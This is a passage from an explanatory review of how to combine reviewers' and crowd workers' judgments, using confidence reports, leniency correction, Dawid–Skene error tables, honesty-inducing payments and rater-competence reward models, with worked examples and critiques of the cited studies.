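| 2 | 354 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 435 | 22 | 3 |
| 4 | 492 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 511 | 27 | 5 |

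Reviewers who chose a confidence score of 5 wrote twice as much as those who chose 1. Confident reviewers also hedged more often in total, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the length of their reviews. The share of sentences that were hedged stayed between 14% and 19%, with no clear trend across confidence scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that the text and the confidence scores are highly consistent, but these figures support that only for length.

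The topics of the hedged sentences did change with confidence. Reviewers with a confidence of 1 hedged most often about whether the paper was clear, and those with a confidence of 5 about whether it was sound. This fits the idea that low confidence often means the reviewer didn't follow the paper. Low confidence may also be a sign of haste. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, with lower confidence and higher scores for the papers.

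None of the studies cited here could test whether confident reviewers are more accurate, because they had no correct scores to compare the reviews with. Agreement between reviewers is the nearest substitute, and it has the weaknesses of any agreement-based measure.

### Citations in place of an answer key

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence tried another substitute, counting how often other researchers had cited each of the 414 accepted papers. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

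| Papers | Reviewers' average rating | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| Accepted | Potential impact | 0.16 |
| Accepted | Confidence | 0.25 |
| Rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score barely predicted citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That may be too harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Still, the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

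Papers whose reviewers were more confident later received more citations, perhaps because those papers were clearly written. This might justify raising the score of a paper whose reviewers are confident, but it doesn't justify giving a paper's more confident reviewer more influence than the others. That would require a different comparison, showing that confident reviewers' scores predict citations better than hesitant reviewers' scores do.

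Citations are a poor measure of a paper's quality because they depend on fashion and on how many people work in the area. A careful paper on an unpopular subject may get very few.

### Calibration with confidence

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, developed a formal way to use reviewers' confidence while also correcting for leniency. They designed it for any panel whose members each see only some of the items, such as a committee that awards grants. Their model is close to the one for NeurIPS:

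score = value of the paper + reviewer's leniency + noise

The difference is that reviewers say how large they think the noise is. A reviewer who gives a paper 70 with an uncertainty of 5 puts a two-thirds chance on the range from 65 to 75. The score's weight is

c = 1 / uncertainty²

A score with an uncertainty of 10 therefore counts a quarter as much as one with an uncertainty of 5. If the form offers only high, medium and low confidence, MacKay and colleagues suggest roughly doubling the uncertainty at each step down. A high-confidence score then counts 16 times as much as a low-confidence one. That ratio looks much too high given the agreement figures from ICLR, which suggested a ratio of about three across most of the scale.

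The method chooses the values and leniencies that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors:

sum of c × (score − value − leniency)²

At the minimum, each paper's value is the weighted average of its scores after subtracting each reviewer's leniency, and each reviewer's leniency is the weighted average of the amounts by which their scores exceed the papers' values. These conditions depend on each other, so a computer solves them together as a set of linear equations. Adding 10 to every value and subtracting 10 from every leniency fits the scores equally well. Setting the average leniency to zero removes this ambiguity.

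Shared papers must also link all the reviewers, directly or through other reviewers. If one group reads only theory papers and another reads only robotics papers, high scores for theory could come from lenient reviewers or good papers, and the data can't show which.

In this example, three imaginary reviewers each score two of three papers. All the scores have an uncertainty of 5 except Reviewer 3's score for Paper Z, which has an uncertainty of 10.

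| | Paper X | Paper Y | Paper Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 72 | 72 | – |
| Reviewer 2 | – | 58 | 68 |
| Reviewer 3 | 56 | – | 48 (unsure) |

Reviewer 1 scored Paper Y 14 points higher than Reviewer 2 did, and Paper X 16 points higher than Reviewer 3 did, so Reviewer 1 looks lenient and Reviewer 3 looks strict. In the full solution, the leniencies are +10 for Reviewer 1, 0 for Reviewer 2 and −10 for Reviewer 3.

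| Method | Paper X | Paper Y | Paper Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 64 | 65 | 58 |
| Average weighted by confidence | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Correcting for leniency only | 65 | 59 | 63 |
| Calibration with confidence | 64 | 60 | 66 |

Paper Z shows how the last row works. Reviewer 2's score stays at 68, and Reviewer 3's rises from 48 to 58 after the correction for strictness. Reviewer 2's score counts four times as much, so the paper's value is (4 × 68 + 58) / 5 = 66. Reviewer 3 scored Paper X 8 points below its value and Paper Z 18 points below, so with the same weights, Reviewer 3's leniency is (4 × −8 − 18) / 5 = −10.

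Paper Y ranks first on either average because it had the most lenient pair of reviewers. Correcting for leniency puts Paper X first, and accounting for Reviewer 3's doubt puts Paper Z first. But six scores are very little evidence for estimating the values of three papers and the leniencies of three reviewers. Even if the reviewers stated their uncertainties correctly, Paper Z's 2-point lead over Paper X has a standard error of 7.5 points.

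The winner also depends on how candidly Reviewer 3 reports uncertainty. If Reviewer 3 had claimed an uncertainty of 5, all the weights would have been equal and Paper X would have come first. MacKay and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours people who overstate their confidence, and say there is a case for calibrating the confidence reports too. They also mention that reviewers may be tougher or more generous on topics they know well. The negative correlation at ICLR could be a sign of this effect, which a single leniency figure for each reviewer can't correct.

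### Testing the method

MacKay and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 15 assessors and 3,000 items scored from 0 to 100. With two assessors per item, plain averages had a mean error of about 10 points, and reducing it to 6 points took more than six assessors per item. Correcting for leniency reduced the error to 6 points with two or three assessors per item, and using confidence as well removed about one more point.

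The simulation favoured the method in three ways. The simulated assessors always reported their uncertainty correctly. Their leniency varied as much as item quality, whereas at NeurIPS 2014 the standard deviation of leniency was less than half that of shared quality. And with two assessors per item, each assessor scored 400 items, which gave the method plenty of data for estimating leniency, while most NeurIPS reviewers had only four papers.

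For a more realistic second test, MacKay and colleagues adapted data from a university's competition for research money, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal. The university funded the ten proposals with the highest plain averages. Calibration with confidence would have kept only five of those ten. The method estimated that the most lenient assessor scored about 18 points too high and the strictest about 25 points too low.

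Nobody knew which proposals were best, so MacKay and colleagues compared how well the methods explained the scores, with a penalty for the extra quantities each had to estimate. Plain averaging came out slightly ahead, followed by calibration with confidence and then by correction for leniency alone, but the order changed when they varied their assumptions. The three methods had about equal support in the data, yet they would have led to funding very different people. Calibration with confidence gave the smallest uncertainty for each proposal's value, about 8 points, but that figure relies on the method's own assumptions and was still too large to settle most of the top ten.

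MacKay and colleagues sensibly conclude that panels need to better plan who assesses what. The grant data provide little evidence that confidence weights improved the decisions.

### Too few papers per reviewer

NeurIPS chairs have adjusted scores for reviewers' leniency since at least 2005, but John Langford, who chaired the ICML conference in 2012, found such adjustments "significantly harmful". Ding, Kamath and colleagues, who quote him in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022), point out that reviewers typically have one to six papers each, which is rarely enough to tell how strict someone is.

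At NeurIPS 2014, differences in reviewers' leniency had a variance of 0.24, and their personal opinions of individual papers had a variance of 1.27. Even if the true quality of the four papers a reviewer scored were known, estimating their leniency from the average gap between their scores and the true values would leave an error with a variance of 1.27 / 4 = 0.32. Subtracting this raw estimate from the reviewer's scores would therefore add more error than it removed.

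A better method moves each estimate most of the way toward zero, as the Bayesian model at NeurIPS 2014 in effect does. The correction then helps, but it removes at most 7% of the error variance in a single score, and less in practice because the method must also estimate the papers' true quality.

Another approach uses only how each reviewer ranks the papers they review. This removes the effect of a reviewer's leniency without having to estimate it. But a reviewer who happens to receive four excellent papers still has to rank one of them last.

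Ding and colleagues suggest getting a longer record of reviewers by using information from other conferences. Their main concern is that correcting scores for reviewers' strictness can reveal who wrote an anonymous review. Suppose a conference publishes its scores, accepts a paper with a lukewarm review and rejects one with a better review. If people know which of two possible reviewers is strict, they can guess who wrote the lukewarm review. They show how a conference can hide the reviewer's identity by sometimes making the decision at random, although it then accepts more of the weaker papers.

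### Weighting reviewers by their agreement with others

Leniency is a small part of the error, so Zahorodnii and colleagues instead estimate how noisy each reviewer is. If three reviewers have noise with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, a plain average has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 4) / 9 = 0.67. Weighting each score by 1 divided by the reviewer's noise variance reduces this to 0.44. MacKay and colleagues use the same formula, but here each reviewer has one weight based on past reviews and doesn't have to report any uncertainty.

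Zahorodnii and colleagues tried this on a 2023 conference on cognitive computational neuroscience (CCN), where 589 authors reviewed 527 short abstracts, with about nine reviews per abstract. They measured a reviewer's noise as the average squared distance between the reviewer's scores and the community's average scores on other abstracts. When they used weights based on this noise to combine a few reviews of a new abstract, the combined score's squared distance from the community's average fell 16%, from 0.055 to 0.046.

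This is a real gain in predicting other reviewers' scores, but it is less clear that it improves the judging of the abstracts. The correlation between two reviewers was only 0.16, so more than a third of the variation in nine-review averages was probably noise. The measure also rewards reviewers for keeping their scores near the average. About 84% of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores was specific to that reviewer. Someone who gave every abstract the conference's average score would have none of that variation and would look much more reliable than an honest reviewer, without giving the organizers any information about the abstracts. Some of the 16% gain may come from giving more influence to people who score near the middle.

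Even in simulations, the method did worse than a plain average when each paper had three reviews, a typical number for a conference. It did slightly better with about nine reviews, and clearly better only with around 20. Estimates of noise are even less stable than estimates of leniency. Estimating reviewers' noise from four papers of known quality will, by luck, give one reviewer in ten at least 3.7 times the weight they deserve, and another one in ten about half the weight they deserve or less. Cooke's method had similar trouble with ten calibration questions.

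Zahorodnii and colleagues also warn against using these weights openly on a reviewing platform, because reviewers would gain influence by copying scores others had already given. They propose that researchers rate one another's reviews instead. The platform would group reviewers with similar ratings and estimate the noise of each group, so that each estimate draws on more data than one reviewer provides. In simulations this beat plain averaging, but only when the platform withheld the least certain scores, which left about 40% of papers without a score. The simulations also assumed that researchers rate reviews without bias.

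The CCN reviewers were all authors too, so Zahorodnii and colleagues checked whether those whose abstracts scored well were more reliable reviewers. The correlation was −0.02, and weighting reviewers by their success as authors did not change the error.

### Choosing reviewers by a test review

A conference can also assess a sample review before accepting someone as a reviewer. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues did this for ICML 2020 in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*. They recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five large American universities, and gave each one of 19 papers to review. Of the 134 who finished, 52 joined the conference as reviewers. The organizers, an outside expert and paper authors chose them by the quality of their written comments, ignoring the scores they gave. Only 12% of the 52 had enough publications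 and reviewing experience to qualify through the conference's normal route for volunteers.

The area chairs later rated every review at the conference from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), without knowing which reviewers had joined through the experiment.

| | Selected novices | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Area chairs' rating of the review (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Reviewer's own confidence (1–4) | 3.05 | 3.03 |
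| Reviewer's own experience (1–4) | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |

The novices wrote better-rated reviews, but they were no more confident and reported slightly less experience. An area chair who relied on those self-reports would have had no reason to favour the novices' reviews.

It is uncertain how much of their advantage came from the selection, because the novices also had mentors, reminders, three papers each instead of an average of 5.4, and papers that matched their interests more closely. None of the 82 people who failed the test reviewed for the conference, so we don't know how they would have done with the same help. Stelmakh and colleagues add that some area chairs may have treated a review's length as a sign of quality. The ratings covered how useful a review was, not whether its score was right. The experiment supports using a work sample to recruit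 reviewers, but it doesn't provide a weight for their scores.

### How well authors predict acceptance

Researchers can predict whether a paper will be accepted and later check the prediction. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted, and received 9,907 answers. The researchers told them in the question that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

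Authors' predictions up to 35% were close to the actual acceptance rates. Above 35%, papers with higher predictions were not accepted more often, so the authors had poor discrimination as well as poor calibration.

More experienced authors predicted slightly better. Authors invited to review for the conference had an average Brier score of 0.36, and those invited as area chairs had 0.33 (lower is better). Predicting 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

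The survey measured authors' confidence, so it is only limited evidence about reviewers. Authors have a stake in the outcome and have put months of work into their papers, and some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked. They were also predicting a committee's decision, while reviewers say how sure they are of their own opinion. The survey also received only 27% of the possible answers. Still, it shows that researchers can be badly overconfident about the review process even when they have just read the relevant statistic, which is a reason to check reviewers' confidence before using it as a weight.

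The survey also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of two papers and rejected the other, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues doubt that papers have the single "true quality" that MacKay and colleagues' model assumes, since the people who know the work best often disagree about it.

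Part of what looks like noise in reviewers' scores may be a difference in values. One reviewer may care most about originality and another about rigour, and neither is mistaken. Weights based on agreement would favour whichever view is more common. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference is bound to make errors, inconsistent ones may be better, because consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every year. The same concern applies to raters of AI answers, whose tastes also differ.

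## Crowdsourced labelling: combining confidence reports with estimated accuracy

Crowd workers can label hundreds of pictures or sentences in an afternoon, whereas conference reviewers usually read too few papers for anyone to measure how reliable they are. Companies and researchers hire crowd workers through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, pay them a few cents for each small task, and usually collect several labels for each item. Many of the questions have a right answer, such as whether a photo shows the Golden Gate Bridge. The workers are anonymous and vary widely in ability, and some click at random to collect the money.

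### Gold questions and agreement

The direct way to measure workers' accuracy is to mix in gold questions, whose answers are already known. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, scatter them at random among the other questions so workers can't tell which answers will be checked. Even a short test catches most people who guess, since a guesser has only a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more of ten yes/no gold questions right. But someone reliable has to supply the answers, and the buyer then pays workers for labels the buyer already has.

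Some checks on workers' reliability don't require questions with known answers. Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, dropped 45 of their 251 workers because their behaviour suggested they were making no real effort. Of these, 19 had answered more than three-quarters of the questions in ten seconds or less, and the rest had given the same answer to every question.

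The other usual measure is agreement. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, calculate how often each worker agrees with others who labelled the same items, then compare this with a simple baseline:

weight = 1 − (1 − agreement) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the estimated accuracy of giving every item the most common label. If that accuracy is 60%, a worker with 90% agreement gets a weight of 0.75, and one with 60% agreement gets zero. The buyer can calculate these weights from the labels they already have, but as with every agreement-based measure, the other workers may be wrong.

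### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A single agreement score treats all mistakes alike. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more detailed method that is still standard. It gives each worker an error table, which records how often they choose each label for each true answer. For yes/no questions, the table needs only two numbers: how often the worker says yes when the answer is yes, and how often they say yes when it is no.

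The algorithm has to find the true labels and the error tables together, because each depends on the other.

1. Make a first estimate of the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat that estimate as correct and fill in each worker's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing. In these later rounds, an item that is 70% likely to be a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.

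Step 3 multiplies the odds, as the log-odds rule does, but uses a separate ratio for each kind of answer:

odds of yes = (odds before any votes) × product over workers of [P(their label if yes) / P(their label if no)]

In this example, three imaginary workers say whether each of 20 photos shows a bird. The last column gives the result of one round.

| Ruth | Sam | Tess | Photos | Majority | Probability of a bird |
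|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | yes | 98% |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | yes | 82% |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | yes | 83% |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | yes | 35% |
| yes | no | no | 1 | no | 34% |
| no | yes | no | 3 | no | 6% |
| no | no | yes | 5 | no | 5% |
| no | no | no | 1 | no | 1% |

The majority sees a bird in ten photos and no bird in the other ten. Taking that as the truth gives these error tables:

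| Worker | Says yes when there is a bird | Says yes when there is no bird |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 10% |
| Sam | 80% | 30% |
| Tess | 90% | 50% |

Tess says yes to half the photos without birds, so her yes is weak evidence. For the photo where Ruth alone said no, Ruth's answer multiplies the odds of a bird by 0.1/0.9, Sam's by 0.8/0.3 and Tess's by 0.9/0.5. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of 0.53, or a probability of 35%, so the algorithm favours "no bird" even though the majority said yes. In the second round this photo counts mostly as a no, which raises Ruth's estimated accuracy on photos with birds, and the probability of a bird falls to 22%.

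### Shared errors and workers with few labels

The same feedback can strengthen a mistake. Suppose five workers sort photos into starlings and thrushes. Four of them mistake every young starling for a thrush, and the fifth is always right. If 20% of the photos show young starlings, the majority vote gets all of those wrong. The error tables then give the four workers perfect scores and the fifth worker an accuracy of 80%. The next round assigns a probability of 100% to the majority's labels, and further rounds will not change them. Gold questions would expose the error only if they included young starlings.

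Baba, in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, warns that methods of this kind often fail on tasks that need specialist knowledge, because most workers may be wrong. One remedy Baba describes is to take the majority vote on sets of questions. Suppose two workers always know the answer and eight guess. On single yes/no questions, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. On a set of ten questions, the two experts always give the same string of answers, while a given pair of guessers matches in only about one set in 1,024. The experts' string is therefore the most common one in at least 97% of sets. Voting on sets works well against guessing, but it wouldn't help with the starlings, because people who make the same mistake also give matching strings.

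Error tables are also unreliable for workers who have labelled few items. A worker who labels three photos and agrees with the majority on all of them gets a perfect table, and can then outvote everyone else. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the worker's record would lower their estimated accuracy to a more sensible 80%. The problem grows with the number of categories. Sorting skin lesions into seven types requires estimating 42 numbers for each worker, so 100 labels provide only two or three labels per number, and a worker may never see a rare type.

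A detailed model of each worker does not always help. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that methods that use an error table for each worker had lower average accuracy across its datasets than majority voting, although they were useful when items had few labels or poor ones. When an item has many labels, the majority is usually right already, so the tables can improve little and may introduce errors.

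Goh and colleagues simplify the model differently, by assuming one typical accuracy for all workers and varying only the weights. They also train an image classifier on the majority's labels and use it as an extra voter. The classifier helps most with pictures that only one worker has labelled, because there are no other workers' labels to compare. On real image data, they found that their method gave better labels and better estimates of workers' accuracy than Dawid–Skene did.

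### Estimating how far to trust each worker's confidence

The Dawid–Skene algorithm gives a worker's guesses the same weight as labels the worker is sure of. Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013) extended it in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers’ Self-reported Confidence Scores* by asking workers how sure they were of each label. Their model treats this stated confidence as a second piece of evidence and estimates for each worker how informative it is.

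For yes/no questions, each worker has the usual error table plus four more numbers: how often they report high confidence for each combination of true answer and chosen answer. Step 3 of the algorithm then multiplies the odds by a second ratio:

P(their confidence if yes, given their label) / P(their confidence if no, given their label)

Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. She reports high confidence for 80% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. Her vote alone multiplies the odds on her answer by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. High confidence doubles this to 4.67, which makes her answer 82% likely to be right. Low confidence divides it by three, which makes her answer 44% likely to be right, so her vote is slight evidence against the answer she chose.

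For a worker who always reports high confidence, the second ratio is 1 and the reports change nothing. If someone is surer when wrong, the ratio falls below 1 and their confidence counts against them. This resembles correcting confidence with a track record, except that Oyama and colleagues estimate everything from the workers' own labels, without known answers. Mistakes that workers share can therefore bias the model's estimates of both their accuracy and how informative their confidence is. If people are surest when they agree with the crowd, as Koriat found, the model will treat their confidence as trustworthy.

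Oyama and colleagues tested an individual version, which estimates the four confidence numbers separately for each worker, and a shared version, which uses the same four for all workers. They also tested majority voting and the original Dawid–Skene algorithm.

In the first test, 100 workers on Mechanical Turk chose between two names for each of ten bird pictures and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers divided the workers into groups, combined the labels within each group, and averaged the groups' accuracy. With five workers per group, the individual version clearly beat the other three methods. With ten, both confidence models beat majority voting and Dawid–Skene. With 50, all four methods did about equally well.

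The second test used 120 yes/no general-knowledge questions on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, with 42 workers and ten answers per question. Majority voting matched the confidence models with all ten answers. With about five per question, the shared version of the confidence model did best, followed by the individual version.

Asking for confidence therefore helped when labels were scarce but did little when they were plentiful, as one would expect if it adds a modest amount of information to each label. But ten pictures are a very small test, and one or two unusual birds could determine which method does best. The individual version's strong result on ten pictures is also surprising, since it had to estimate six numbers for each worker from ten labels.

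Oyama and colleagues suggest that the shared version won the second test because workers' average confidence varied less than in the first, but this is doubtful because they had split each worker's reports into "high" and "low" at that worker's own median. Everyone therefore had roughly equal numbers of each, which removed most differences in average confidence. For the same reason, the models made little use of the correlation of 0.455 between workers' average confidence and their accuracy on the birds. Any gain came mainly from how well each worker's confidence distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

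Confidence is less useful without such a model. Yasmin and colleagues had workers look for a target shape in cluttered images, then added up the raw confidence behind each answer. On an easier set of images, this weighted vote was right 70% of the time and a plain majority 73%. On a harder set, the weighted vote was right 72% of the time and the majority 69%. The sets had only 64 and 72 images, so each gap amounts to about two images. Ties also lowered the plain majority's score. Using confidence only to break them raised it to 71% on the harder set, closing most of the gap.

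Yasmin and colleagues then trained several standard classifiers on images with known answers. One input was the share of workers who had voted no. When the researchers added the average confidence of the yes voters and of the no voters, accuracy on the harder images rose from 72–76% to 80–82%. On the easier images it fell from 86–89% to 81–86%, and on both sets together it fell by two or three points. These results don't support a general rule, but they suggest that confidence adds more when the votes alone are not very informative.

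### A theorem against asking for confidence

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, conclude that confidence reporting does not improve performance if workers may skip questions. In their setting, a buyer identifies an object through yes/no questions. Three questions can distinguish eight kinds of object. A worker who skips one of the three narrows the choice to two kinds, and both receive that worker's weight. The kind with the largest total weight is chosen.

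Li and Varshney derive this weight for each worker:

weight = μ^(−n)

Here μ is the crowd's average probability of answering a question correctly, and n is the number of questions the worker answered. If μ is 0.8, someone who answers one question gets a weight of 1.25 and someone who answers three gets 1.95. A worker's weight goes to the correct object only if all n answers are correct, which happens with an average probability of μⁿ. The formula offsets this by giving more weight to workers who answer more questions. It doesn't use stated confidence. Li and Varshney conclude that buyers should offer a skip button and not ask for confidence.

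Li and Varshney assume that workers know their exact probability of being right and report it honestly, which favors using confidence, although workers report only a range, such as 75% to 100%. Two other choices produce the negative result. First, the formula maximizes the average weight that goes to the right answer while holding the average total weight fixed, which isn't the same as making the right answer win as often as possible. Second, the last step of the proof replaces the worker's expected accuracy, *given the reported range*, with the average for the whole crowd, which removes the reports from the formula without showing that they are useless.

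The formula can make a group less accurate than weighting votes by reported confidence would. In a simple case, three workers answer one yes/no question. Their probabilities of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and each honestly reports whether theirs is above or below 75%. Everyone has answered one question, so the formula gives them equal weights and the group is right 84.4% of the time. Votes from workers who report being above 75% are right 87.5% of the time on average, and the other votes 62.5%. The log-odds rule gives these votes weights of 1.95 and 0.51, so one confident worker can outvote two hesitant ones, and the group is right 87.2% of the time.

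The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the log-odds rule, which Li and Varshney say is best when each answer's probability of being right is known exactly. They say their own formula applies when it isn't, but the example shows that even two broad ranges can improve on that formula.

Their practical advice is better than the proof. Skipping is a simple confidence report, and it removes the answers that should get the least weight. If the workers in the example had skipped whenever they were less than 75% sure, everyone who answered would have reported the upper range, and the reports would have added no further information. How much a confidence scale adds to a skip button depends on how finely workers can judge their confidence in the answers they don't skip.

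Li and Varshney also tested whether confidence reports could at least estimate μ, by taking the midpoint of each reported range. Gold questions gave the best estimates overall. With four ranges, the confidence-based estimate could not exceed 87.5%, the midpoint of the top range, however good the crowd was. All their evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show how real workers use a skip button.

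### Paying for honest confidence

Real workers may have reasons to misreport their confidence. Suppose a buyer pays 10 cents for every right answer and nothing for a wrong or skipped one. Someone who is 55% sure can expect 5.5 cents from answering and nothing from skipping, so they should never skip. If the form also asks for confidence, "absolutely sure" pays the same as "moderately sure", so workers who suspect that confident people will get more work in future should tick "absolutely sure" every time.

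Shah and Zhou designed payments that give workers the highest expected reward for being honest. In their simplest scheme, a worker starts with 10 cents and gets three gold questions hidden among the rest. Each right answer to a gold question doubles the reward, up to 80 cents, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering therefore raises a worker's expected reward only if they are more than 50% sure.

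That threshold makes sense for questions with many possible answers, but on a yes/no question nobody should be less than 50% sure of their preferred answer. The buyer can set any threshold T by multiplying the reward by 1/T for each right answer. With T at 75%, a right answer raises the reward by a third. For a worker who is 60% sure, answering would multiply the expected reward by 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8, so they should skip the question.

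In the version with confidence levels, workers who admit some doubt lose less when they are wrong. The next table applies Shah and Zhou's formulas to a case where the buyer wants workers to skip below 60% confidence, say "moderately sure" from 60% to 80%, and say "absolutely sure" above that. The last three columns show the expected reward multiplier for each choice.

| Report | If right | If wrong | Worker is 55% sure | Worker is 70% sure | Worker is 90% sure |
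|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | × 1 | × 1 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moderately sure | × 1.4 | × 0.4 | 0.95 | **1.10** | 1.30 |
| Absolutely sure | × 1.5 | × 0 | 0.83 | 1.05 | **1.35** |

In each of these columns, raters earn the most by reporting their confidence honestly. A rater who exaggerates from "moderately" to "absolutely" sure gains little if the answer is right and loses everything if it is wrong.

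Many other payment rules also reward honesty, including the Brier score and rules that add up separate rewards for each gold question. Shah and Zhou prove that only theirs also meets the mild condition that a worker who claims the highest confidence on every gold question they answer, and gets all of those wrong, must receive the minimum payment. Their scheme also pays less for guessing. With three yes/no gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who answers everything at random can expect 10 cents from the skip-based scheme and 40 cents from an additive one.

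Shah and Zhou tested their schemes on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. Each task had three groups of 35 workers: one used an ordinary form that paid a fixed amount per correct answer, one used the skip scheme, and one used the confidence scheme. Workers using the two new schemes made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, often less than half as many, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. As intended, workers' more confident answers were also more accurate.

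Part of the fall in errors is automatic, because workers skip the hardest questions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of the forms, since the ordinary form had no skip button or confidence boxes. Shah and Zhou acknowledge that workers who see a payment rule for a few minutes won't fully understand it, and they expected moderate changes in the amounts would have made little difference. So the experiment supports letting workers express doubt, but it is weaker evidence that the exact payment formula matters.

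Payment also can't correct workers' honest mistakes about their own accuracy. A worker who feels 95% sure but is right 70% of the time will still choose "absolutely sure", and will earn less. Such mistakes may be common. Oyama and colleagues mention a test that asked people for the probability that an answer was right, and more than 60% of the responses were 0% or 100%. A careful buyer would therefore want both payments that encourage honesty and a correction for each worker's confidence habits. The payments need gold questions, however, and Shah and Zhou point out that these may not exist when the question is about a subjective preference.

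### How well calibrated the combined labels are

Most of these methods produce a probability as well as a label. A buyer may use the probability to decide which items need another opinion, so its calibration matters. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared several methods on 39 sets of human labels with known answers. For majority voting, they took the winning answer's share of the votes as its probability.

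They found that majority voting was underconfident and that Dawid–Skene was overconfident. For example, if five workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, an answer that gets four of the five votes is 98.5% likely to be right, but majority voting gives it a confidence of only 80%, its share of the vote. Dawid–Skene multiplies the workers' odds and would correctly give 98.5%. However, it would give the same figure if the four workers had all copied the same website, which would be far too high.

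Singer and colleagues prove that multiplying the odds gives perfectly calibrated probabilities when the workers' error rates are known and their errors are independent. Vote shares don't become calibrated even in a very large crowd, unless the workers are almost always right. If each worker in such a crowd is right 70% of the time, the winning answer gets about 70% of the votes but is almost always correct.

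The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a method's probabilities and the share of its labels that were right. GLAD is related to Dawid–Skene but also estimates each item's difficulty. CrowdFM is a neural network trained on artificial crowds.

| Method | Average gap | Gap after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
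| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two possible answers, the formula is the same as for extremizing, but here it usually has to move probabilities toward 50%. With T = 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. The researcher chooses T using items with known answers.

This more than halved the gap for Dawid–Skene but barely helped majority voting, probably because a four-to-one vote has the same share whether the workers are good or bad, so a single adjustment changes both cases equally. Averaging the vote shares with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before scaling reduced the majority vote's gap further, to 8.5 points.

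Temperature scaling needs few gold questions because it estimates one number for the whole crowd instead of a table for each worker. But it never changes which label is most probable. If Dawid–Skene assigned nearly 100% probability to each of its labels in the starling example, scaling could lower those probabilities to about 80%, the true share of correct labels. It would lower them for adult and young birds alike, and the young starlings would still be mislabelled.

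## Reward models that estimate each rater's competence

The Dawid–Skene algorithm estimates how often each worker gives the right label. Developers can use a similar method to estimate the competence of raters who compare AI answers, but it has to allow for some comparisons being much easier than others. Almost anyone can tell a clear answer from gibberish, but careful raters may disagree about which of two good answers is better. The Bradley–Terry model already represents a comparison's difficulty by the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers can add the rater's competence to this model in two main ways.

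### A flipped label or a weaker response to quality

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three colleagues published in 2013, assumes that a rater forms a preference as the Bradley–Terry model describes and then sometimes reports the opposite. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, and q is the chance that the rater reports their preference the right way round, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

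Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. The other model multiplies the score difference by a coefficient for the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × d)

A β of 1 gives the ordinary model, a β of 0 describes a rater who guesses, and a negative β describes a rater who tends to choose the worse answer. The table uses a score difference of 1. The last two columns give the pull of one comparison, which is how strongly it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's.

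| β | Chance of choosing the higher-scored answer | Pull if the rater chooses it | Pull if the rater chooses the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | −0.27 |

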